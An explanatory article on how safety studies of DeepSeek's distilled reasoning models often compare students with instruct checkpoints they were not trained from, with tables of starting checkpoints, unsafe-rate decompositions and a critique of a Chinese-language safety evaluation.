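# Safety lost or never instilled: base and instruct starting checkpoints in comparisons of distilled reasoning models

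## Which checkpoints the distilled reasoning models were trained from

Reasoning distillation trains a language model, the student, on step-by-step reasoning written by a stronger model, the teacher. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1, and six smaller students trained on its output. Safety researchers have tested these students heavily since then. Many of their studies report that the students refuse fewer harmful requests than an ordinary chat model of the same family, and conclude that distillation makes a model less safe. Whether this conclusion is justified depends on which model the training started from, and the studies often omit this or get it wrong.

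Developers build a chat model in stages. In the first, pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or word fragment) across a large body of text. DeepSeek pretrained DeepSeek-V3, the model family behind R1, on 14.8 trillion tokens, according to its paper *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model's weights, and a base checkpoint is one saved after pretraining alone. A base checkpoint continues whatever text it receives. It has not yet been trained to follow or refuse instructions, though it can pick up traces of both behaviours from its pretraining text. DeepSeek noticed, for example, that some of the web pages it used for V3 contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. Some developers pretrain further on mathematics, which produces a math-specialised checkpoint such as Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model with about seven billion parameters from Alibaba's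 Qwen family.

Instruction tuning comes next, usually in two steps. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer collects prompts with good responses and adjusts the weights to make those responses more likely. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own responses, a rule or a second model scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The result is an instruct checkpoint, the kind of model most people have talked to. Safety tuning is the part of this training meant to make the model refuse harmful requests or handle them safely. Developers can include refusals in the fine-tuning examples or give dangerous answers lower rewards. Most instruct checkpoints have had some safety tuning, and base checkpoints have had none.

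Comparing a distilled model with a checkpoint it wasn't trained from can make a safety gain look like a loss. In a hypothetical example, a base checkpoint refuses 10 of 100 harmful requests, and the instruct version of the same model refuses 90. A researcher trains the base checkpoint on a teacher's reasoning, and the resulting student refuses 40. Distillation made the model safer, raising its refusals from 10 to 40. Comparing the student with the instruct version would wrongly suggest that distillation removed 50 refusals, which the student never had.

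A student's starting checkpoint is the model whose weights its reasoning training began with. The reference model is the model a study compares the student with. The comparison is a matched pair if these are the same model and a mismatched pair if they differ. Identifying which kind of pair a study used requires a reliable record of each student's starting checkpoint.

### How DeepSeek made its six students

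DeepSeek trained the teacher from DeepSeek-V3-Base, first fine-tuning it on a few thousand examples of readable reasoning and then running reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and similar tasks. It then fine-tuned again on a much larger set of examples and ran a second round of reinforcement learning, meant in part to make the model harmless. For that round, DeepSeek trained a safety reward model, which rates responses as safe or unsafe, on 106,000 prompts with labeled responses. The reward model rated the whole response, including the reasoning. DeepSeek used the rewards for general helpfulness and harmlessness only in the final 400 of the round's 1,700 steps.

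DeepSeek trained the students in a single stage, fine-tuning each of six open models from the Qwen family and Meta's Llama family for two to three epochs (passes through the data) on about 800,000 examples. It used batches of 64 examples, each up to 32,768 tokens long, and lowered the learning rate, the size of each adjustment to the weights, to a tenth of its initial value. The company wrote that adding reinforcement learning could have improved the students substantially, but that it wanted to show what distillation could do and would leave that step to other researchers.

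*DeepSeek-R1* reports that the set held 804,745 examples, including 395,285 for mathematics, 211,129 for code, and about 20,500 for science and logic. The remaining 177,812 were general examples, such as creative writing, factual questions and role-play, partly reused from DeepSeek-V3's fine-tuning data. The breakdown has no safety category, though the general examples may have taught the distilled models something about refusing.

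According to the paper's data appendix, DeepSeek sampled the reasoning examples from the checkpoint produced by the first round of reinforcement learning, before it used the safety reward model to train the teacher. Elsewhere, the paper describes all 800,000 examples as generated by DeepSeek-R1 itself. If the appendix's more detailed account is right, most of the text the distilled models were trained on was generated before the teacher's own safety training.

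Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) reviewed this record for two of the students, the 7B and the Llama 8B, in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* They also found that the teacher had a dedicated safety reward, while the students had no documented safety-specific training. They compared both students with GPT-OSS-20B, which OpenAI explicitly trained to reason over written safety policies before answering. DeepSeek could have left a safety stage unreported, but that would contradict its own account, which describes the students' training as supervised fine-tuning only and specifies the data.

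### The six starting checkpoints

DeepSeek lists the model behind each student in an appendix, with the learning rate it used.

| Student | Starting checkpoint | Kind of checkpoint | Initial learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | math-specialised | 1 × 10⁻⁴ |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | math-specialised | 8 × 10⁻⁵ |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | Qwen2.5-14B | base | 7 × 10⁻⁵ |
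| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Qwen2.5-32B | base | 6 × 10⁻⁵ |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | base | 5 × 10⁻⁵ |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | instruct | 2 × 10⁻⁵ |

Five of the six students therefore started from models that had not been instruction-tuned. Only the 70B student started from the instruct model it is usually compared with, so that comparison measures a change made by distillation only in its case.

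The other five names probably refer to base checkpoints, not to instruct models whose suffix DeepSeek dropped. In the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families, the bare name belongs to the base checkpoint and the instruct version carries the suffix. The *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) includes Qwen2.5-14B and Qwen2.5-32B among its base models. DeepSeek also kept the suffix in the one row where it applies. DeepSeek's model card, the descriptive page that accompanies a released model, repeats the same six pairs and adds licence notes that trace the 8B student to "Llama3.1-8B-Base" and the 70B student to Llama3.3-70B-Instruct. The notes give only the family for the Qwen students, but the table and Qwen's naming rule are still good evidence that those students started from base checkpoints.

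The 70B student is also more than twice the size of the next largest, and its initial learning rate was a fifth of the smallest student's. If it turns out safer than the other five, its starting checkpoint is one of several possible reasons.

### Other distilled reasoning models

DeepSeek later distilled an updated teacher, DeepSeek-R1-0528, into one new student, DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B. Its release notes say it used the teacher's reasoning "to post-train Qwen3 8B Base". LM Studio, a company that repackages open models for home computers, gives the same origin in its model card, *DeepSeek R1 0528 Qwen3 8B*. The student's name can be misread because Qwen changed its naming between generations. "Qwen2.5-14B" is a base checkpoint, but "Qwen3-8B" is a finished reasoning model, which Qwen distilled from a larger one, as Yamaguchi and colleagues note. The Qwen3 base checkpoint has "Base" in its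 name, so anyone who applies the Qwen2.5 naming rule to Qwen3 will pick the wrong reference model.

*OpenR1-Distill-7B* comes from Open R1, Hugging Face's open project to reproduce DeepSeek's work. Its model card gives the starting checkpoint as a variant of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, altered only to handle longer texts. Open R1 fine-tuned this checkpoint for five epochs on 350,000 R1 reasoning traces in mathematics, code and science, with no reinforcement learning. The resulting model closely resembles DeepSeek's 7B student, which also derives from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and the two score similarly on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition (52.7 for Open R1's model and 51.3 for DeepSeek's). Unlike DeepSeek, Open R1 published its training set, which leaves out the general examples that DeepSeek mixed in.

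Other groups mostly started from instruct checkpoints. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) surveys the replication projects and lists the initial checkpoint of each. LIMO (817 examples) and s1.1 (1,000 examples) both started from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. OpenThinker, the OpenThoughts project's model series, used 114,000 examples and started from the 7B and 32B instruct versions of Qwen2.5. Of the nine projects compared, only DeepSeek and one other fine-tuned Qwen2.5 base models. DeepSeek's distilled models, which safety researchers test most often, are therefore unusual in their starting checkpoints.

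| Model | Starting checkpoint | Kind of checkpoint | Where the origin is recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | Qwen3 8B Base | base | DeepSeek |
| OpenR1-Distill-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | math-specialised | Open R1 |
| s1.1 | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | instruct | Zhang and colleagues |
| LIMO | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | instruct | Zhang and colleagues |
| OpenThinker (7B, 32B) | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | instruct | Zhang and colleagues |

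The last three rows rely on a survey, which is a less reliable source than a developer's own statement, and this survey gets at least one model's starting checkpoint wrong. *Light R1 14B DS*, a model card from a rival project, also lists Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct as the starting checkpoint for OpenThinker-32B.

### How the record became confused

Some of the confusion comes from the introduction of *DeepSeek-R1*, which says that the students surpass "their original instruction-tuned counterparts". This is fair as a claim about test scores, since every starting checkpoint either has an instruct version or is one. But the word "original" suggests that DeepSeek started from those instruct versions, which is wrong for five of the six students. The table that corrects this impression is deep in the appendix.

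NVIDIA hosts copies of several of the students, and on its card for *deepseek-r1-distill-llama-8b* it wrongly lists the "Base Model" as Llama3.1-8B-Instruct. On its card for the 14B student, it correctly names Qwen2.5-14B. NVIDIA also states on the 8B card that it did not develop the model and refers readers to DeepSeek's own card. DeepSeek's version should take precedence because DeepSeek trained the model and wrote "Llama3.1-8B-Base" in its licence notes.

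Zhang and colleagues list the starting checkpoint of the 14B student as "Qwen2.5-Math-14B", but the results in the *Qwen2.5-Math Technical Report* (2024) cover only 1.5B, 7B and 72B models. Someone probably inferred the name from the checkpoints of the two smaller students. The survey also lists an Open-R1 model trained from Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct on 220,000 examples. This is probably a different model from the one on Open R1's card, though from the same project, because the dataset sizes differ and its AIME 2024 score is 36.7 instead of 52.7. The project therefore appears to have trained two students with nearly the same name, one from a base checkpoint and the other from an instruct checkpoint.

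The developers' text on the Hugging Face page for OpenR1-Distill-7B correctly gives the base model as Qwen2.5-Math-7B, but the site's "model tree" on the same page gives Qwen2.5-7B. The tree seems to go back one generation too far, to the general model from which Qwen made the mathematical one. *LLM Encoder vs. Decoder* (2025), a paper on detecting machine-written Chinese, makes the same substitution for DeepSeek's 7B student, treating it as a fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B with the same pretraining data.

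The review *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) calls the students "Qwen2.5-based" and "Llama-3.1-based", which is accurate but could refer to either base or instruct checkpoints. *ChatAD* (2026), a paper on finding anomalies in time series, mistakenly credits the Llama 8B student with the reinforcement learning that DeepSeek applied to the teacher. DeepSeek may also have encouraged this mistake, because one appendix describes an experiment that used reinforcement learning on the 7B student to test a reward for keeping to a single language.

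Some of these errors matter more than others. Naming Qwen2.5-7B instead of Qwen2.5-Math-7B as the starting checkpoint is a small error, because neither model had instruction tuning. Naming Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct instead of Llama-3.1-8B is more serious, because it implies that the student started from a safety-tuned model, and any shortfall in refusals will then look like damage. *Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (2025) makes this second kind of error by listing six Instruct models as the students' starting checkpoints, which is correct only for the 70B.

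### Two meanings of "base"

Much of this trouble arises because "base" has two meanings. It can mean a checkpoint that has only been pretrained, or any model that another model was built from. Instruct models are very often called bases in the second sense, even though they have had further training after pretraining.

DeepSeek's paper uses "base model" in both senses without noting the change. It calls DeepSeek-V3-Base "the base model", in contrast to DeepSeek-V3, "the instructed model", so the term there refers to a training stage. It also lists Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct in a column headed "Base Model", where the term means the model that another model was trained from. The safety appendix uses the term in a third sense, where the "base models" of DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3 are the finished models without the external filter that DeepSeek adds in its own service.

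Later papers also count instruction-tuned checkpoints as "base models". *Stands to Reason* (2025), a study of how well models recognise idioms, defines base models as the open models from which DeepSeek fine-tuned its students. This definition groups the instruction-tuned Llama 3.3 70B with Qwen2.5-14B. The study also tests the intermediate mathematical model behind the smaller Qwen students. The survey by Zhang and colleagues says LIMO's data works well for fine-tuning "base models", but a later table lists LIMO's starting checkpoint as Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct.

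The opposite abbreviation is just as common. In *Table-R1* (2025), a paper on answering questions about tables, the labels "Qwen2.5-7B" and "Llama-3.1-8B" look like base checkpoints, but the appendix lists the full names of the models used, and all the Qwen2.5 and Llama names end in "-Instruct". Without such a list, a reader who sees "Llama-3.1-8B" next to DeepSeek's 8B student cannot tell whether the pair is matched.

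## How the choice of reference model changes the measured loss

Safety studies usually score a model by its unsafe rate, the share of its responses to harmful requests that a judge marks as unsafe. The judge is normally another language model. Some papers call this figure the attack success rate or the harmfulness rate. Let U(B) be the unsafe rate of a base checkpoint, U(I) that of the instruct checkpoint in the same family, and U(S) that of a student distilled from the base checkpoint. A study that compares the student with the instruct checkpoint reports U(S) − U(I) as the safety lost. Adding and subtracting U(B) splits this figure into two parts:

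U(S) − U(I) = [U(S) − U(B)] + [U(B) − U(I)]

The first bracket is the change in safety from distilling the student's own starting checkpoint. The second is the checkpoint gap, the difference in safety between the base and instruct versions, which existed before distillation.

Suppose the base checkpoint has an unsafe rate of 40%, the student 30% and the instruct checkpoint 5%. A study that compares the student with the instruct checkpoint reports a safety loss of 25 points. But distillation made the model 10 points safer than the base checkpoint it started from. The study reports a loss because the base checkpoint was already 35 points less safe than the instruct checkpoint. A gap of this size is realistic. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (Latif, Dailey and colleagues, 2026) reports unsafe rates of 39.0% for the base version of OLMo 3, an open model family,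 and 3.9% for its final instruct version.

The equation holds for any three rates measured with the same requests, judge and generation settings. If the instruct checkpoint is safer than the base, the gap is positive, and the reported loss overstates any harm that distillation did to the student's starting checkpoint. Distillation made the student less safe than that checkpoint only if the reported loss is larger than the gap. Without U(B), a reader can't tell whether the student became more or less safe.

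For four of DeepSeek's distilled models, *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) correctly treats the distilled model and the instruct model as separately trained from the same base model, and compares each with that base. A difference between the distilled and instruct models can therefore come from the training of either one. *Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* describes its results as the negative impact of distillation because it incorrectly treats the instruct model as the distilled model's starting checkpoint.

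### The two-by-two design

Let S′ be a student trained on the same distillation data as S, but starting from the instruct checkpoint. A complete experiment would measure four models.

| Starting checkpoint | Without distillation | With distillation |
|---|---|---|
| Base | U(B) | U(S) |
| Instruct | U(I) | U(S′) |

Most studies of DeepSeek's students measure U(S) and U(I), which are diagonal from each other in the table and so differ in both respects. Anyone can measure U(B) by downloading and testing the base checkpoint. U(S′) is harder to obtain because DeepSeek released no instruct-start version of its five smaller students and did not publish the 800,000 examples that another group would need to make one.

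With all four rates, a researcher could calculate the effect of distillation on the base checkpoint, U(S) − U(B), and on the instruct checkpoint, U(S′) − U(I). These effects could easily differ. In the invented example, the instruct checkpoint can improve by at most 5 points and the base checkpoint by up to 40. The instruct checkpoint has also learned refusals that further training might erase, while the base checkpoint has few to lose. If the distillation data were so extensive that the starting checkpoint stopped mattering, S′ would also end at 30%, and the same data would have made the base checkpoint 10 points safer and the instruct checkpoint 25 points less safe. But S′ might equally stay at 5%. The other three rates are compatible with either outcome, so results from base checkpoints cannot show what happens to instruct checkpoints.

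A mismatched comparison can also be right by accident. If S and S′ end up equally unsafe, then U(S) − U(I) equals the loss that distilling the instruct checkpoint would have caused. A researcher could defend the usual comparison by assuming that training on 800,000 examples erases the influence of the starting checkpoint, but testing that assumption would require training S′.

Experiments with other kinds of fine-tuning suggest that the starting model often matters. *Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) compares 1.7-billion-parameter models pretrained on ordinary web text with models pretrained on text that included rewritten harmful material, refusals and moral lessons. Both kinds of model had low unsafe rates after the same instruction tuning, which included safety examples. After further fine-tuning on GSM8K, a set of harmless school mathematics problems, the ordinary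 model's unsafe rate nearly quadrupled, to 38.8%. The safety-pretrained models changed little, and the version with the most safeguards ended at about 8%. *Can Native Safety Travel?* (2026) uses the same before-and-after test on GSM8K for models with different pretraining. Neither experiment involves long reasoning written by a stronger teacher, so the size of the effect may not carry over to distillation.

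The starting model also matters when the training is meant to improve safety. *Beyond SFT* (2025) reports that safety fine-tuning barely helped Granite-4.0-Tiny-Preview but clearly helped DeepSeek's 7B student. Granite started with the better safety score, so it had less room to improve. But the DeepSeek student finished ahead of it, which means a higher score than Granite's was possible.

### Three questions that need different comparisons

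Someone choosing between DeepSeek's 14B student and Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct can find out which is safer to deploy by comparing the two directly. Neither the base checkpoint, which few people would offer to users as a chatbot, nor the two models' training history matters for this choice. If the student gives unsafe responses to 30% of harmful requests and the instruct model to 5%, the student is the riskier choice, even if distillation made it safer than its base checkpoint.

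A researcher who instead wants to know what training did to a particular checkpoint needs a matched pair, meaning that checkpoint and the model trained from it. *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* (2025) used this design. It subtracted each starting model's harmfulness score from that of the model fine-tuned from it and tested whether the average difference was above zero. Supervised fine-tuning increased harmfulness substantially, while reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a rule checks whether an answer is correct, had a negligible effect. Because each fine-tuned model was compared with its own starting model, differences in safety between the starting models could not produce this result.

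A developer planning a new reasoning model may ask whether an instruct checkpoint would keep its safety through distillation. Answering that requires comparing S′ with I. A student that started from a base checkpoint provides only indirect evidence, for the reasons above.

In the invented example, the instruct model is 25 points safer to deploy than the distilled model, distillation made the base checkpoint 10 points safer, and the effect of distilling the instruct checkpoint is unknown. These claims are consistent. The error is to treat the 25-point gap as the effect of distillation on either checkpoint.

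Some researchers choose instruct references for a reason beyond deployment. *Hán Dān Xué Bù (Mimicry) or Qīng Chū Yú Lán (Mastery)?* (2026), a cognitive study of reasoning distillation, compares all six of DeepSeek's students with instruct models. It argues that a teacher passes on both the ability to follow instructions and a way of reasoning. A base checkpoint has neither, so comparing the student with it would mix the two effects. An instruct model already follows instructions, which should leave only the reasoning to explain the difference.

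The point about mixed effects is correct, and it applies to safety. A base checkpoint might give fewer unsafe responses after distillation because it has learned to recognize a prompt as a request. U(S) − U(B) includes this effect along with everything else the distillation data taught. But an instruct reference doesn't isolate reasoning either. The student and the instruct model learned to follow instructions from different data, and the instruct model's training usually included safety tuning, a difference too important to ignore in a study of refusals. A better control would be the same base checkpoint fine-tuned on the same questions and final answers, without the reasoning.

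Studies can also report two comparisons. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025), OpenAI tested a new form of safety training on a pair of models meant to differ only in that training. It also compared two production models, o3 and GPT-5 Thinking, which differed in architecture, data and general ability as well. OpenAI called the production pair more realistic but "not as clean an ablation", meaning it was worse at isolating a single cause. The two pairs showed broadly similar patterns. A study of DeepSeek's students could likewise report U(S) − U(I) for people choosing a model and U(S) − U(B) for people studying distillation.

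### Why the base checkpoint is hard to score

Testing the base checkpoint takes little effort, but the result can be misleading. Chat models are trained to receive each request inside a template, a fixed arrangement of text that marks where the user's message ends and the reply begins. A base checkpoint may never have been trained on that template, and may continue the text instead of answering.

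In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave several base models 500 mathematics questions and recorded how often each model answered instead of continuing the question. The Llama and DeepSeek models answered more often when the question came in a template from DeepSeek's R1 work, which introduces a conversation between a user and an assistant. The Qwen2.5 models did best with no template, answering every time. Liu and colleagues suspect that Qwen's pretraining text included questions joined directly to their answers.

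The template also had a large effect on accuracy. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the starting checkpoint of DeepSeek's 7B student, averaged 38.2% on five mathematics benchmarks with no template, 26.5% with Qwen's own template and 0.0% with the R1 template. These benchmarks don't measure safety, but a template that can reduce accuracy to zero could plausibly also change how the model responds to harmful requests. Using one template for both the base checkpoint and the student keeps the input constant but may severely impair the base checkpoint's performance. Giving each model its best template avoids this, but then the models receive different inputs. The safest approach is probably to report U(B) under several templates and check whether the conclusion changes.

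Maini and colleagues avoided templates by rewriting harmful requests as unfinished text for the model to complete. On this test, their ordinary base model had an unsafe rate of 44% and their safety-pretrained one 11%. The method suits comparisons between base checkpoints but is less useful for the equation above. A student's rate on chat requests and a base checkpoint's rate on unfinished text come from different tests, so the difference between them means little.

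Incoherent text can also distort a base checkpoint's safety score. *Controlling Refusal Behavior of LLMs via Stiefel-Constrained Rotation Steering* (2026) reports an unsafe rate of 73% for Falcon3-7B-Base, but warns that much of the model's output is degenerate continuation rather than real help with the request. Other judges may instead count incoherent text as safe. The judge supplied with SORRY-Bench, a set of harmful requests, classifies only whether a response complies with the request. Nonsense doesn't comply, so it should receive the same score as a refusal, and a base checkpoint that produces a lot of nonsense would look safe.

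Errors in scoring the base checkpoint don't change the reported loss, because U(S) − U(I) doesn't contain U(B), but they do change how that loss is divided between distillation and the checkpoint gap. If 15 of the base checkpoint's 40 points in the invented example came from nonsense wrongly marked as unsafe, its true rate would be 25%. The checkpoint gap would shrink from 35 points to 20, and the 10-point gain from distillation would become a 5-point loss. A study that adds the correct reference model but scores it badly can therefore still get the direction of distillation's effect wrong.

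### Lost capability and disagreeing judges

These problems affect fine-tuned models too. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, warn that common tests for misbehaviour after narrow fine-tuning can count a loss of capability as misalignment. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, show how this happens in matched pairs. They argue that researchers should choose training settings by how well the model learns its task, as a practitioner would, and only then measure safety.

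The study started from the instruct versions of four models, which its tables call "Base". It fine-tuned each on five harmless datasets, using four training configurations and five epochs per run. Four of the datasets have answers that can be checked automatically: GSM8K, science questions with written reasoning (Science10k), multiple-choice science questions (ARC) and true-or-false reading questions (BoolQ). The study then tested the models on 1,840 harmful questions from four sources. Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier from Meta, classified the responses as harmful or not. The table gives the percentage it flagged as harmful, using the checkpoint with the highest task accuracy for each combination.

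| Fine-tuning data | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.4 | 5.1 | 27.0 | 6.8 |
| GSM8K | 11.2 | 6.9 | 8.5 | 7.0 |
| Science10k | 10.8 | 3.6 | 14.2 | 5.7 |
| ARC | 10.7 | 6.5 | 48.7 | 35.8 |
| BoolQ | 17.1 | 7.8 | 5.2 | 7.1 |

The largest measured losses of safety, those of the two Qwen models after training on ARC, are probably mostly false. Training on ARC teaches a model to answer with a single letter, and the models began to answer harmful questions the same way. Llama Guard marked many of these replies as unsafe, although a single letter contains no usable instructions. Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend always reporting perplexity, which measures how improbable a text is according to a language model, because high values can reveal incoherent responses. For Qwen3-4B, checkpoints with higher perplexity also tended to have higher harmfulness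 rates.

The Science10k results are more relevant to distillation because the training examples contain reasoning, though much less than R1 writes. The harmfulness rate fell for three of the four models. Across the datasets, safety generally worsened during the first two epochs and then recovered. A study that stopped training early could report a safety loss that would have mostly disappeared by the time the model was good at its task.

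The measured effect also depended on the judge and the questions. When Vishnubhotla and colleagues fine-tuned the models on Alpaca, a general instruction dataset, the SORRY-Bench judge marked more responses as compliant than Llama Guard marked as harmful, because some responses answered the request safely without refusing. For the smallest Llama model, the two measures often moved in opposite directions during training. After fine-tuning on GSM8K, the 8B Llama model was safer than its starting checkpoint on the SORRY-Bench questions but less safe on BeaverTails-Intent, a set of 500 clearly harmful requests. Both comparisons used a matched pair, so the right reference model alone does not determine even the direction of the measured effect.

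Searching responses for phrases such as "I'm sorry" is a poor way to compare a student with its reference, though it takes less compute than using a judge model. *Group-Balanced Supervised Fine-Tuning for Knowledge-Intensive Domains* (2026) found that phrase matching undercounts refusals in fine-tuned models, by an amount that depends on each model's style. It could therefore miss more refusals from a student that has learned to refuse in R1's style than from an instruct model that uses stock phrases. Reasoning models can also reach the output limit before giving a final answer. Latif and colleagues do not count a missing answer as a refusal, and they warn against comparing absolute rates from different judges.

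Automatic judges can differ widely in how well they agree with people. In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) had five graduate students label 550 responses to harmless requests that sounded harmful, then compared those labels with the verdicts of three automatic judges. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. Kappa was 0.81 for a judge with strict instructions, 0.60 for the classifier WildGuard and 0.48 for the judge that the study used on harmful requests. That last judge often counted a response as compliant when it only appeared to help. It was right 98% of the time on a separate check of 120 responses, so its low kappa may reflect the difficulty of the borderline cases.

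Chance in training adds further uncertainty. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) examined 150 fine-tuned checkpoints and found that the random seed, the sampling temperature (how randomly the model chooses each token) and the training data all affected measured safety, often substantially. DeepSeek released only one student of each kind, so nobody can measure how much a second run would have differed. A difference of a few points between a student and its starting checkpoint is therefore weak evidence about the distillation recipe.

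### Instruct checkpoints vary widely in safety

The checkpoint gap also depends on which instruct model a study uses. Kim and Kim measured how often four released instruct models complied with the plainly harmful prompts in AdvBench and MaliciousInstruct.

| Instruct model | AdvBench | MaliciousInstruct |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B-it | 3% | 4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 7% | 4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 13% | 25% |
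| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 | 69% | 78% |

The Mistral model complied with most of the harmful requests. It had either little safety tuning or tuning that didn't work, and its developers have not published enough about the training for outsiders to tell which. A model with "Instruct" in its name can follow instructions, but it may not refuse harmful ones.

Kim and Kim also fine-tuned Mistral's base checkpoint on 1,024 general examples and 256 examples of refusals with explanations. The resulting model complied with 1% of the AdvBench requests and none of the MaliciousInstruct requests. Kim and Kim did not report the base checkpoint's compliance rate. Using Mistral's instruct model as the reference instead would suggest that this small amount of training cut compliance by about 70 percentage points. A reference model that isn't the starting checkpoint can therefore exaggerate a gain in safety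 as well as a loss.

The range is just as wide among smaller models. *SafeTune* (2026) reports that, on one set of harmful prompts, Qwen3.5 0.8B gave harmful responses 74.5% of the time, Gemma3 1B 54.0%, and Llama3.2 1B less than 8%. "Deepseek-R1 1.5B", presumably DeepSeek's smallest student, had the lowest rate, 5.8%, and often gave a stock refusal. The student looks very safe compared with Gemma but ordinary compared with Llama. Neither comparison shows how distillation changed the safety of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, the checkpoint the student started from.

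## R1 students compared with instruct models they were not trained from

China Unicom, a telecommunications company, tested the safety of all six of DeepSeek's R1 students in Chinese. Its paper, *Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts*, presents the results as safety before and after distillation, although only the 70B student is compared with the model it was trained from.

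### What the Chinese test measures

The questions come from a benchmark that a China Unicom team built around a Chinese government standard for generative AI services. *CHiSafetyBench* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2024) describes the benchmark's two tasks.

One task has 1,567 multiple-choice questions about recognising risky content. They cover discrimination, violation of values, commercial violations, infringement of rights, and the accuracy and reliability of content in sensitive services such as medical information. In one question, the model must choose which of four actions does not invade another person's privacy. The score is the share of correct answers, so it measures knowledge about risks more than willingness to refuse.

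The other task has risky questions that a model should decline, all about discrimination or violation of values (which includes terrorism, separatism, pornography and false information). A judge model, Qwen-72B, classifies each response as a risky answer, a harmless answer, a plain refusal, or a refusal with responsible guidance. The refusal rate counts both kinds of refusal, the responsibility rate counts only refusals with guidance, and the harm rate counts only risky answers. A harmless answer therefore lowers the refusal rate without raising the harm rate. This matters because some of the questions, such as why people in the western region are generally poor, do not ask for dangerous help.

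The judge's ratings correlated well with the majority vote of three people on 563 responses (0.82 to 0.84 on three measures). Those responses came from ordinary chat models, so the check did not cover the kind of long reasoning R1's students write.

### Five mismatched pairs

Each cell gives the instruct model's score, then the student's, in percent.

| Student | Instruct reference | Accuracy | Refusal rate | Responsibility rate | Harm rate |
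|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct | 51.50 / 54.44 | 58.96 / 58.96 | 49.24 / 47.08 | 15.77 / 7.13 |
| Qwen-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | 70.01 / 66.50 | 64.15 / 60.48 | 62.20 / 49.03 | 7.13 / 3.02 |
| Llama-8B | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 69.18 / 76.45 | 60.69 / 59.40 | 44.71 / 50.76 | 3.67 / 3.02 |
| Qwen-14B | Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 91.64 / 81.88 | 63.93 / 59.40 | 63.71 / 50.54 | 0.00 / 1.30 |
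| Qwen-32B | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 87.68 / 82.13 | 63.71 / 62.85 | 63.28 / 52.70 | 0.00 / 0.86 |

Averaged over these pairs, the students score 1.7 points lower on accuracy, 2.1 points lower on refusals and 6.6 points lower on responsibility. Their harm rate is 2.2 points lower, which is an improvement. China Unicom acknowledges the lower harm rate but concludes that distillation generally degrades safety.

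Most of the apparent loss of responsibility is a change in how the models refuse. The 14B student refused with guidance 13.2 points less often than its instruct reference, but its overall refusal rate was only 4.5 points lower, because it gave plain refusals 8.9% of the time and the reference did so 0.2% of the time. For the 32B student, refusals with guidance were 10.6 points lower and overall refusals 0.9 points lower.

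The higher harm rates of the 14B and 32B students are based on very few responses. The percentages fit a set of 463 questions, with six risky answers from the 14B student, four from the 32B student and none from either instruct model. If each risky answer were equally likely to come from either model in a pair, all six would come from the same model one time in 32, and all four would do so one time in eight.

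The original benchmark had 563 risky questions, about 100 of which followed an earlier conversation. China Unicom may have left out those questions, which are much harder. Qwen1.5-14B-Chat, an older model, had a harm rate of 10.9% on them and 0.2% on single questions. On an easy set, an instruct model can have a harm rate of 0%, and a student can then only match it or look worse.

### Why some scores rose

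China Unicom offers an explanation for why two students beat their references on accuracy. It suggests that the smallest instruct model, a mathematics specialist, had weak safety to begin with, and that DeepSeek's 800,000 training examples reinforced its knowledge of safety. But the student was not trained from that instruct model. It started from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which the study did not test.

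The examples could still have improved the student's general abilities, which would help with multiple-choice questions. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) reports that fine-tuning on this data restored the teacher's general abilities. A broad gain in safety knowledge fits the results less well, because the student scored higher than its reference in four risk areas but much lower on discrimination (38.3% against 50.7%).

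China Unicom explains the Llama student's result by saying that Llama saw little Chinese text in pretraining and that the distillation data made up for it. This explanation could still hold after correcting the starting checkpoint, since Llama-3.1-8B and its instruct version share the same pretraining. The distillation data may well have included a lot of Chinese. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, the base model behind the teacher was trained especially on English and Chinese.

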